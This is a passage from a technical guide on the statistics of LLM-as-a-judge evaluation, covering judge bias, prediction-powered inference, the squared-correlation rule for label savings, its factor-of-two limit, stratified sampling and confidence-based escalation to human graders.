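Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the judge's average error. If a share $\theta$ of outputs is good, and the judge passes a share $s$ of good outputs and $\alpha_v$ of bad ones, the error is

$$\alpha_v(1-\theta) - (1-s)\theta$$

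In the example, bad notes that the judge passes add 4 points and good notes that it fails remove 8, for a net error of −4 points. The error changes with the share of a system's notes that are good. The same judge would overrate a system with 50% good notes by 5 points and underrate one with 90% by 7 points, so the 40-point gap between them would appear to be 28 points.

Judge scores can even reverse a ranking of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for models that are strictly better than their judge at yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, and a team scores two models by how often they agree with the judge. Model A gets right every question the judge gets right and half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. Model B gets every question right. Model A agrees with the judge on the 80% they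 both get right and the 10% they both get wrong, so it scores 90%. Model B agrees with the judge only on the 80% the judge gets right, so it scores 80% and ranks below Model A.

### Correcting the average with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average score over all the outputs. People then grade a random sample of those outputs, and the team adds the average difference on that sample (human score minus judge score) to the judge's overall average.

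In the example, the judge passes 76% of the 10,000 notes, and people grade 200 of them. They approve 16 notes that the judge failed and reject 8 that it passed. The judge is therefore too harsh by $(16-8)/200$, or 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 80%.

In symbols, let $f$ be the judge's score and $Y$ the human score. The judge scores $N$ outputs, and people grade $n$ of them. The estimate is

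$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

On average, the first term equals the judge's mean score, and the second equals the human mean minus the judge's mean, so the two add up to the human mean. This holds for any judge, even one that scores at random.

The judge's bias cancels only if people grade a random sample of the outputs the team wants to know about, and the team has not tuned the judge on those labels. If a team adjusts a judge until it matches all 50 of its labels and then reuses them for the correction, the correction is zero and the estimate is the judge's average, with whatever bias remains on other outputs. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it reproduces any errors reviewers make.

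A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. With a coin-tossing judge, the differences between human and judge scores vary more than the human scores themselves, and the team would need over two and a half times as many labels as it would without the judge. To prevent this, a later version of the method gives the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

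Here $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average human and judge scores on the sample, and $\bar f_N$ is the judge's average score on all outputs. A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 removes the judge's scores from the estimate.

This form shows why a judge helps. Suppose the judge passes 76% of all the notes but only 72% of those in the sample. The sample probably has a larger share of bad notes than the full set, so the human average is probably too low. The formula raises it by $\lambda$ times 4 percentage points.

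### The squared-correlation rule

The best weight follows from the variance of the estimate. Writing $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ for the variances of the human and judge scores,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left(\lambda^2\sigma_f^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)\right)$$

The last bracket is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge scores, substituting this weight gives

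$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sigma_Y^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

The squared correlation, $\rho^2$, is the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores account for. The formula averages that share over all $N$ outputs and the rest over only the $n$ outputs that people graded.

Human grading alone, with $n^*$ labels, has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n^*$. As the number of judge scores grows without limit, the second term vanishes, and the two methods are equally precise when

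$$n = n^*(1-\rho^2)$$

The share of labels saved is therefore the squared correlation, so a squared correlation of 0.5 halves the labels needed. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) offer this as a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) reach the same result in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* by using control variates, an older technique for making simulations more precise.

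The effective sample size $n^*$ is the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own. For the call notes, the squared correlation is 0.43, so with plenty of judge scores, 200 human labels give the same precision as about 351 would alone. The margin of error falls from 5.5 points to 4.2.

With unlimited judge scores, the last section's correction, which uses the judge's measured error rates, would need about 265 labels in this example to match 200 labels used alone, so it would be worse than not using the judge. Prediction-powered inference would need 148 with a weight of 1 and 114 with the best weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the error-rate correction, even with a weight of 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) maps the error rates at which that correction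 beats human grading alone.

A judge can agree with people often and still save few labels. The judge in the earlier kappa example had 90% agreement, but its squared correlation is 0.07, so it would save 7% of the labels. In the version with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the same agreement would have saved 64%. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have almost any level of agreement and save nothing. For example, if 90% of outputs are good and a judge passes a random 90% of all outputs, it agrees with people 82% of the time, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs.

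A judge can be badly wrong and still save labels. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) point out in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* that a constant error does not increase the number of human labels needed, because the correction removes it exactly. Even a judge that applies a scale backwards is useful, because its weight becomes negative. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, therefore warn against interpreting the squared correlation as a measure of agreement.

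Disagreement between people also limits the saving. If annotators differ only by independent noise, a judge that perfectly predicted their average opinion would have a squared correlation with one annotator's scores equal to the unsquared correlation between two annotators' scores. That correlation was 0.40 on the ELI5 answers in the last section, so even this judge would save only about 40% of the labels if one person graded each answer.

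When a team compares two systems on the same inputs, the number of human labels saved depends on how closely the difference between the judge's scores for the two systems correlates with the difference between people's scores. This correlation can be much lower than the correlation for either system alone. A judge whose scores mostly reflect how hard each request was may predict human scores well for both systems, but the difficulty cancels out when the team subtracts one system's scores from the other's.

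### Planning the number of labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the missing human scores as a missing-data problem and arrives at the same variance. Solving it for the number of labels gives

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2 n^*/N}$$

In Kim's example, an investigator wants the precision of 200 human labels and has a judge with a squared correlation of 0.7. With 2,000 judge scores, the investigator needs $60/0.93$, or 65 human labels after rounding up. More judge scores cannot reduce this below 60. The table applies the formula to other cases with the same target.

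| Outputs the judge scores | Labels if $\rho^2=0.3$ | Labels if $\rho^2=0.5$ | Labels if $\rho^2=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 165 | 134 | 93 |
| 800 | 152 | 115 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 145 | 106 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 102 | 61 |
| Unlimited | 140 | 100 | 60 |

The first few hundred judge scores provide most of the saving. With a squared correlation of 0.7, the first 400 scores save 107 labels, while going from 2,000 to 10,000 saves only four more. Beyond a few thousand outputs, a team would gain more from improving the judge than from running it on more outputs.

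The team has to estimate the squared correlation from a pilot study, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If 50 pilot labels show a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.82. The team might then need from 66 to 145 labels to match the precision of 200 labels used without the judge. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value, because a value that is too high leaves the final estimate less precise than intended. Small samples also make the usual formulas less reliable. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard significance test could report false differences too often when there were few labels.

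A team can save a little more by concentrating labels where the judge is weak. Kim considers 1,000 outputs of two kinds, 500 of each, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching 200 human labels takes at least 94 labels, 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take 102. A poor split, with 150 labels on the first kind and 45 on the second, would take 195 and save almost nothing.

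The gain from this method, called stratified sampling, was at most 12.9% in the configurations Kim tested, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, it was only about 2%. The gains are modest because the best number of labels is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, a rule that *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) derives for surveys with several questions. In Kim's example, the judge leaves 3.5 times as much variance unexplained on the second kind of output, but that kind should get only about 1.9 times as many labels.

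### The factor-of-two limit

The rule gives the saving for a known correlation but not the highest correlation a judge can reach. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can cut the required human labels by more than half in the hardest case, where the judge is no better than the new model it evaluates.

The theorem assumes that human scores are pass or fail, that people grade a random sample, and that the correction uses only the scores, not the content of the outputs. It also assumes that the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good. In a yes-or-no classification task, this upper limit means exactly that the judge is no more accurate than the model. For other tasks, comparing the two rates makes sense only if judging an output is about as hard as producing it.

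In the first part of the proof, Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, to show that no other method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The saving therefore cannot exceed $\rho^2$.

They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half. Their more general proof replaces each verdict with the probability $r$ that an output with that verdict is good. In the call-note example, $r$ is about 0.95 after a pass and 0.33 after a fail. Predicting the human score with $r$ leaves an average squared error of $r(1-r)$. The probability that the prediction gives to the human's actual verdict is, on average,

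$$r^2+(1-r)^2 = 1-2r(1-r)$$

Let $A$ be the mean of this quantity over all outputs, so that the mean squared error is $(1-A)/2$. The human scores have a variance of $\theta(1-\theta)$. The squared correlation is the share of this variance that the prediction removes:

$$\rho^2 = 1-\frac{1-A}{2\theta(1-\theta)}$$

If the judge's agreement is no higher than $\theta$, then $A$ is no higher than $\theta$ either, as Dorner and colleagues show separately. Replacing $A$ with $\theta$ gives

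$$\rho^2 \le 1-\frac{1}{2\theta} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model produces 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, and the judge makes 100 errors, the same as the number of bad outputs. In the best case, the judge fails all 100 bad outputs and wrongly fails 100 good ones, so an output it fails is equally likely to be good or bad. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and it approaches 0.5 as the model gets closer to perfect. A judge that passed everything would also make 100 errors, but it would save no labels.

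If the model answers yes-or-no questions and is right whenever the judge is, the limit on the saving drops to one ninth. For Model A in the earlier example, the saving would be about 1%.

### When larger savings are possible

Kim's example cuts the labels from 200 to as few as 60, which is more than the theorem allows. The two results are consistent because Kim assumes a squared correlation of 0.7, which a pass/fail judge can reach only by making fewer errors than the system. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the system, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, the effective sample size can grow by a factor of up to $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes half as many errors as the system could therefore save up to 75% of the labels.

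That is an upper limit, and most judges will save less. The call-note judge errs on 12% of the notes while the system fails on 20%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and the judge could save at most 70% of the human labels. It actually saves 43%. To save 70%, a judge would have to err on no more than about 6% of these notes.

Larger savings are most plausible when the judge is much stronger than the system it checks, as when a company uses a leading model to check a cheaper one. They are also plausible when a team has enough old labels to train a specialised judge, or when checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, finding a phone number in a call note is easier than writing a good note, so even a weak judge might make few errors.

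Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict can raise its correlation with human scores, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for such judges when the human scores are still pass or fail. The theorem no longer applies if people grade on a scale, such as 1 to 5. The squared-correlation rule still applies, although using a nonlinear function to convert judge scores to human scores may save more labels than multiplying the judge scores by a single weight.

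The theorem also rarely applies to head-to-head comparisons between evenly matched systems, because each system wins about half the time and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The saving can still be small. If the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, it must agree with people more than 85% of the time to save over half the labels. Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above half in their tests on existing data.

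### What refinement is worth

Refining a judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a trustworthy average only if the refinement raises the judge's correlation with human scores. Making a judge one point more lenient on every output may bring its average closer to the human one, but it saves no labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes a case where recalibration nearly eliminated the average bias, yet using the judge's scores saved almost no labels.

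Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 raises its square from 0.25 to 0.49. With unlimited judge scores, a team that wants the precision of 200 labels would need 102 labels instead of 150. The table compares this saving with the 540 hand-graded outputs that one study in the first section used to tune its judge, assuming that tuning on that scale brought such an improvement.

| Precision wanted, in human labels | Needed at correlation 0.5 | Needed at correlation 0.7 | Saved per evaluation | Evaluations to recover 540 labels |
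|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 51 | 24 | 23 |
| 200 | 150 | 102 | 48 | 12 |
| 500 | 375 | 255 | 120 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 510 | 240 | 3 |

A team that evaluates one system once would use far more labels on such a project than it saved. A team that tests a new version every week at the 200-label level would need about three months to save as many labels as it used, if the judge keeps its higher correlation on the new versions. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend tuning when there are many future models to evaluate. They train their judges on human preferences already collected for other models, so tuning requires no new labels.

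If a team has a fixed number of labels, those it uses for tuning the judge are not available for the correction. Ye and colleagues derive a break-even rule, under which tuning and then correcting beats human grading alone only if the tuned judge's squared correlation exceeds the share of labels used for tuning. A team that uses 50 of its 200 labels for tuning needs a squared correlation above 0.25.

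Beating the judge the team already has is harder. If that judge has a correlation of 0.5, 200 labels have an effective sample size of 267. If the team uses 20 of them to raise the correlation to 0.7, the remaining 180 have an effective sample size of 353. If reaching 0.7 takes 64 labels, the effective sample size is 267 again, and if it takes 100, the effective sample size is 196, slightly below the 200 the team would have without the judge.

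Ye and colleagues also calculate the best way to split labels between tuning and correction. They assume that the variance left after tuning on $s$ labels follows a power law, $as^{-\alpha}+b$, where $b$ is the part that tuning cannot remove. If $b$ is zero, the best share to spend on tuning is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or one third when $\alpha$ is 0.5. If $b$ is above zero, the best share is smaller and shrinks further as the total number of labels grows. In experiments with simulated survey answers, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that keeping 60–80% of 1,000 human responses for correction worked best.

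Algorithms can partly avoid the trade-off through cross-fitting. They tune one copy of the judge on half the labels and correct it with the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This is hard to do by hand, because a person who has studied the first half will still remember it when working on the second.

The power law describes fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, and may not apply when people edit a rubric. A manager who tells the judge that surnames are allowed in call notes may fix hundreds of verdicts without using any labels. Such refinement mainly requires time. At 15 seconds per label, saving 48 labels saves 12 minutes, so a 40-minute editing session would take longer than the time it saved in one evaluation. At six minutes per label, as in the ELI5 experiment, saving 48 labels saves almost five hours.

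Besides saving labels, refining a judge can improve its individual verdicts. Prediction-powered inference corrects only the average, so a judge that decides which call notes reach a customer's file would still reject the same good notes.

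## How much labelling was saved in tests on existing human ratings

Researchers can measure how many labels a judge saves by using a dataset in which people have already graded every output. They treat the result calculated from all the human grades as the right answer. The method under test then estimates that result using only the judge's scores for every output and a small random sample of the human grades. The researchers repeat this with many different samples and record how far the estimates usually fall from the right answer. If 150 human grades plus a judge come as close as 200 human grades alone, the judge has saved 25% of the labels.

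This test design leaves out part of the human work. People had finished grading the data before the test began, so it doesn't include criteria drift. The judge is also ready-made, so nobody uses labels or time to build it. None of the tests described here compared the savings from a judge before and after a person refined it.

### Comparing translation systems

WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition, publishes human ratings of many systems' translations of the same texts. Gao and colleagues used six of its datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, 11 to 17 translation systems and 25 to 35 automatic metrics. They tried to estimate the difference between the average human scores of each pair of systems. In each trial, they used human scores for 20 to 200 texts and metric scores for 800 others. They ran 1,000 trials for each setting.

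GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model to score translations, gave very narrow 95% intervals when used without human labels, and these contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With prediction-powered inference, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

Gao and colleagues then defined a saving ratio for each metric. For two systems, they take the difference between the human scores on each text and the difference between the metric's scores on the same text. The squared correlation between these differences is the share of labels that the metric saves, if metric scores are plentiful. The saving ratio is the average of this share over all pairs of systems:

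$$\text{saving ratio} = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} r^2$$

The table gives the ratio for the best metric on each dataset and for BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. The last column gives an estimate of how many labels a team saves by having people grade both systems on the same texts instead of different ones. This estimate is calculated from the average increases in variance that Gao and colleagues report for separate texts.

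| Dataset | Best metric | BLEU | Same texts for both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% | 56% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 56% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 36% |

A team that needed 200 labelled texts to compare two English–German systems could therefore manage with about 169 if it used the best metric. The best metrics were specialised models trained to predict translation quality. Versions of GEMBA, which are closer to the judges that most companies use, saved 6% to 9% on the three datasets that included them. On five of the six datasets, giving both systems the same texts saved more labels than any metric did, and it requires no judge.

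The savings are small partly because differences between systems are hard to predict. Averaged across metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation between metric and human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for a single system, depending on the dataset, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for the difference between two systems.

A metric can also rank whole systems well but save almost no labelling. On the Japanese–English data, BLEU's average score for each system had a correlation of 0.94 with the average human score, but its saving ratio was 1.6%. The correlation is high because averaging over a thousand texts removes most of BLEU's errors on individual texts. A team with only a few human labels uses the metric to correct for which texts happened to be graded, so it needs a metric that is accurate on individual texts.

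Gao and colleagues tested whether the ratio predicts actual savings by counting how many labels each pair of systems needed for an 80% chance of detecting the true difference, with and without each metric. Metrics with higher ratios saved more labels, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across the six datasets. The number saved also depended on the pair, and was small when one system was obviously better, because a few human labels were then enough.

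In simulations with 20 labels and two equally good systems, the usual significance test wrongly found a difference in 7% to 12% of trials, rather than the intended 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the sign of each difference.

### Scoring a single model

Estimating one model's score is easier than comparing two models, and it saves more labelling. Dorner and colleagues measured the savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbot replies. On MMLU, a judge marked another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The researchers calculated the largest possible saving from the correlation between these marks and the true ones, assuming unlimited judge scores.

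On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as judge nearly doubled the value of the human labels for some models, but never fully doubled it. On MMLU, the gain was often much smaller, and it exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. When GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, the gain stayed below two, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model and the theoretical limit of two therefore did not apply.

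Dorner and colleagues increased the gain for every model judged by using the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to each answer, instead of only its first choice. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate. All these models are now old, but the pattern may well hold for newer ones because it depends mainly on how much stronger the judge is than the model it judges.

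Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review found similar or smaller gains. The effective sample size never doubled and seldom grew by more than 50%, an increase that would cut the number of labels needed by one third. With the automatic metrics of 2018, it grew by only about 10%.

### How good a judge has to be

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules, based on the squared correlation, for deciding whether to use a judge. The paper introduces evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to common significance tests. In simulations with 1,000 outputs, Arawjo varied the judge's accuracy and the number of human labels, then calculated how many labels a test without the judge would need for the same chance of detecting a difference.

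At a squared correlation of 0.4, each human label used with the judge was worth about 1.5 labels used without it, which saved a third of the labelling. At 0.6, each was worth about 2.3, which saved 57%. At 0.2, each could be worth as little as 1.06. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In the simulations, these thresholds corresponded to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43, respectively.

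The gain also depends on how many outputs the judge scores. With a squared correlation of 0.4, 50 labels are worth about 81 when the judge scores 1,000 outputs, but only 62.5 when it scores 100.

Under Arawjo's rule, a team comparing translation systems should have dropped every metric in Gao and colleagues' study, because none had an average saving ratio above 0.19. That seems too strict when professional translators do the grading and the metrics already exist and cost almost nothing to run. The rule makes more sense for a judge that a team still has to build, because a 10% saving in labelling might never make up for the work of building it.

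Arawjo's simulations also show why uncorrected judge scores can mislead even when agreement with people is high. On five-point scales, tests on these scores produced false positives most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". When a judge makes little random error, even a small bias in its scores can easily produce a statistically significant difference. With pass/fail verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These figures show how bad the problem can get, but they don't measure how often it occurs, because Arawjo built biases into the simulated judges.

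In one constructed example, such a bias hides a real improvement. A student adds style rules to a program that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The rules improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorten it, and the judge prefers long answers. On 60 interviews, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, although the judge's overall agreement with the student's grades is 0.83. The student grades the feedback from both versions on 15 interviews. With those 30 grades, the corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

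### Choosing which outputs to label

A judge can also help a team choose which outputs people should grade. In the call-note example from the last section, the judge passes 76% of 10,000 notes. A random sample of 200 might by chance contain too many notes that the judge failed, which prediction-powered inference corrects afterwards. The team could instead draw 152 notes at random from those the judge passed and 48 from those it failed. This sample has the same mix as the full set, so the average of its human grades needs no correction. The variance of that average is 43% lower than with an ordinary random sample, the same reduction that prediction-powered inference gave with the best weight.

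A correction adds nothing to a sample drawn this way when the judge gives only two verdicts, but it might help when the judge gives finer scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot replies, with 648 to 2,870 items each, and a fourth dataset, AttributedQA. In that dataset, 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions, and people checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

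The researchers sorted the items into ten bins by automatic score and sampled a quarter of the items in each bin. They then applied a linear correction within each bin. In the main tests, the best correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. With a quarter of the items already labelled, that is equivalent to saving roughly 1% to 4% of the labels. Corrections reduced the error more when there were fewer, wider bins.

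Automatic scores may be worth more than a few percent, because sampling by score had already captured most of their benefit. So a team that uses both methods can't expect to save the sum of the two. Sampling by score also suits teams with simple needs, because its result is a weighted average of human grades that a manager can check by hand.

Teams can try to reduce the error further by taking more labels from the bins where people's grades vary most. On some datasets, this helped more than the correction did. On others it increased the error, because the automatic scores indicated high confidence in bins where the human grades varied a lot, so those bins received too few labels.

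Adaptive auditing is meant to avoid this mistake. People grade a small pilot sample, and the team uses those grades to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. A cautious version moves only part of the way from the score-based plan towards the plan based on the pilot grades. It reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems on AttributedQA, but on the preference data it beat the score-based plan in only one of eight set-ups.

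Even on AttributedQA, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Using the pilot grades both to allocate further labels and to compute the final estimate can cause part of this problem. If all five pilot answers from one bin happen to be good, the plan sends few further labels to that bin, and those five grades carry too much weight in the estimate.

The apparent benefit also depends heavily on what the method is compared with. Liu and colleagues tested another adaptive method, RobustASI, which selects items for labelling where the prediction seems uncertain. It beat random selection within the same procedure for 18 of 19 systems, but beat simple proportional sampling from score bins for only four. Lower error for each system also did not always help identify the best one. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling and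 a stratified human average, and adding complexity only if it improves the result the team needs.

### Auditing with a judge or without one

A team may prefer to label outputs directly rather than use its labels to measure a judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and MMMU-Pro, a similar set with images. Each of eight models judged the other seven, giving 56 judge-model pairs on each benchmark.

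Using a judge saved labels in 6 of the 56 judge-model pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The largest saving was 31% compared with direct auditing, when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many labels as direct auditing.

Choi and colleagues' condition for saving labels explains how an accurate judge can do so badly. Let $\theta$ again be the share of good outputs, and $s$ and $\alpha_v$ the shares of good and bad outputs that the judge passes. The judge's verdicts have a standard deviation of $\sigma_g=\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ on good outputs and $\sigma_b=\sqrt{\alpha_v(1-\alpha_v)}$ on bad ones. The judge saves labels only when

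$$\theta\sigma_g+(1-\theta)\sigma_b < (s-\alpha_v)\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

For the call-note judge, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.28, so using the judge would increase the number of labels needed. If it passed only 5% of bad notes instead of 20%, the left side would fall to 0.28, the right side would rise to 0.34, and the judge would reduce labelling by about 30%. Most judges in the study passed nearly all the good answers, but several also passed many bad ones.

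These results understate the possible savings in one way, because the method corrects the judge's average with its measured error rates instead of using the more efficient prediction-powered inference. They also overstate the savings, because the calculation assumes that the team can collect the ideal numbers of good and bad outputs for measuring the judge and leaves out the work of finding them.

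Choi and colleagues also tried direct auditing with samples chosen by the evaluated model's own stated confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. When 200 labels were divided among confidence levels in proportion to the number of answers at each level, the typical error in estimating this accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. The standard formula gives about 2.8 points for a plain random sample, so sampling by confidence saved roughly a fifth of the labels without any judge. Taking the same number of labels from each level raised the error to 4.56 points, much worse than a plain random sample, because most answers fell into a few levels.

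### Adding more judges

Averaging several judges can raise the correlation with human scores, but only as far as their errors differ. If each of $k$ judges has a correlation of $\rho$ with people and $r$ with each other judge, and their scores have the same spread, the average of their scores has a squared correlation with people of

$$\frac{k\rho^2}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.6. One judge saves 25% of the labels, three save 34% and thirty save 41%. Going from three judges to thirty therefore saves about seven more percentage points but costs ten times as much, and no number of similar judges could save more than 42%. A second judge from a different company may help more than many copies of the first, if it makes different mistakes. Human labels are still needed to correct a panel, because averaging cannot remove a bias that all its members share. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations,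 a combination of judges still produces a false finding.

### What each saving leaves out

The results count different things, so the percentages in this table are not directly comparable. All are savings in labels, not in hours.

| Test | Labels saved | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: best translation metrics | 9–19% when comparing two systems | Building the metrics; finding out which is best |
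| Gao and colleagues: BLEU | 0.3–4% when comparing two systems | Writing the reference translations |
| Dorner and colleagues: models as judges | Usually under 50% when scoring one model | Judge calls, assumed unlimited |
| Arawjo: simulated judges | About 33% at a squared correlation of 0.4, and 57% at 0.6 | Labels for tuning the judge |
| Liu and colleagues: correction after sampling by score | About 1–4% beyond what the sampling saves | Running the judges on every item |
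| Choi and colleagues: correction by error rates | Up to 31%, but a saving in only 6 of 112 pairs | Finding enough wrong answers; judge calls |
| Choi and colleagues: sampling by model confidence | About 20% for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro | Asking the model for its confidence |

### Escalating uncertain cases

A company that has to decide whether each call note goes into a customer's file needs reliable individual judgments, not just an accurate average. For such decisions, a team can use escalation, in which the judge decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., 2024) presents a method of this kind.

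A judge that states a confidence of 0.9 may agree with people much less than 90% of the time. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models that Choi and colleagues tested were overconfident about their own answers, by as much as 60 percentage points. A team therefore needs human labels to measure how often its own judge agrees with people at a given confidence.

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs and wants the judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the outputs it decides alone. People first grade a random 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then tests a fixed list of confidence thresholds, starting with the strictest. For each, it counts the disagreements above the threshold and calculates a 95% upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It stops at the first threshold whose limit exceeds 10% and uses the one before.

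| Threshold | Graded outputs above it | Disagreements | Upper limit | Automated, of the other 800 | Total human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 7.7% | 320 | 680 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 8.6% | 480 | 520 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 10 | 11.0% | 600 | 400 |
| None | 200 | 30 | Not tested | 800 | 200 |

The team chooses a threshold of 0.90. The judge decides 480 of the other 800 outputs, and people grade the remaining 320. Including the 200 they graded to set the threshold, people grade 520 of the 1,000 outputs, which saves 48% of the labels. On the next 1,000 outputs, the team could use the same threshold and save about 60%, provided the judge and the kind of outputs stay the same.

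At the disagreement rate seen in the sample, people would reject about 20 of the judge's verdicts. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would save another 120 labels but raise that number to about 40. The judge agreed with people on 93% of the sample above that threshold, but 150 outputs are too few to rule out a true agreement below 90%. With no threshold, people would reject about 120 verdicts.

In at least 95% of cases in which a team follows this procedure, the judge will meet the target on new outputs of the same kind. This guarantee holds even though the team tests several thresholds, because it tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. The guarantee applies to all the automated verdicts together, so the judge could still be wrong on half of the notes about refunds if such notes are rare. For assurance about refunds, the team has to grade enough of those notes to test them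 separately.

Stricter targets take many more labels. To show 95% agreement by this method, a team needs at least 59 graded outputs above the threshold with no disagreements, and to show 99% it needs at least 299. In the example, even the strictest threshold would fail a 95% target, so people would have to grade everything until the team had collected more evidence or improved the judge.

Dorner and colleagues warn that escalation can also distort comparisons between systems if how often the judge escalates cases depends on how well the evaluated model performs. If a team leaves out the uncertain cases, a system whose failures are hard to recognise may look better than it is. Having people grade those cases reduces the problem but does not correct the judge's confident mistakes. In the example, if all 20 wrong verdicts were passes, the system's score would be 2 percentage points too high.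 The team should therefore also grade a small random sample of the outputs that the judge decided alone, to help show when the threshold has stopped working.

### Whether a judge can replace a person

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, compares a judge with individual human annotators. At least three people grade the same outputs. For each annotator in turn, the team checks, output by output, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

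To win, the judge doesn't have to be better than the person. The team chooses an allowance, $\varepsilon$, for how much worse it may be, given that it is cheaper. Let $p_J$ be the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and $p_H$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins if a significance test shows that

$$p_J > p_H - \varepsilon$$

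Suppose three people grade 100 outputs. Compared with the first annotator, the judge agrees better with the other two on 20 outputs, worse on 15, and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so $p_J$ is 0.85 and $p_H$ is 0.80. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge wins the comparison (p = 0.006). With no allowance, it would not (p = 0.2). The allowance can therefore decide the outcome, so a team should set it before looking at the data.

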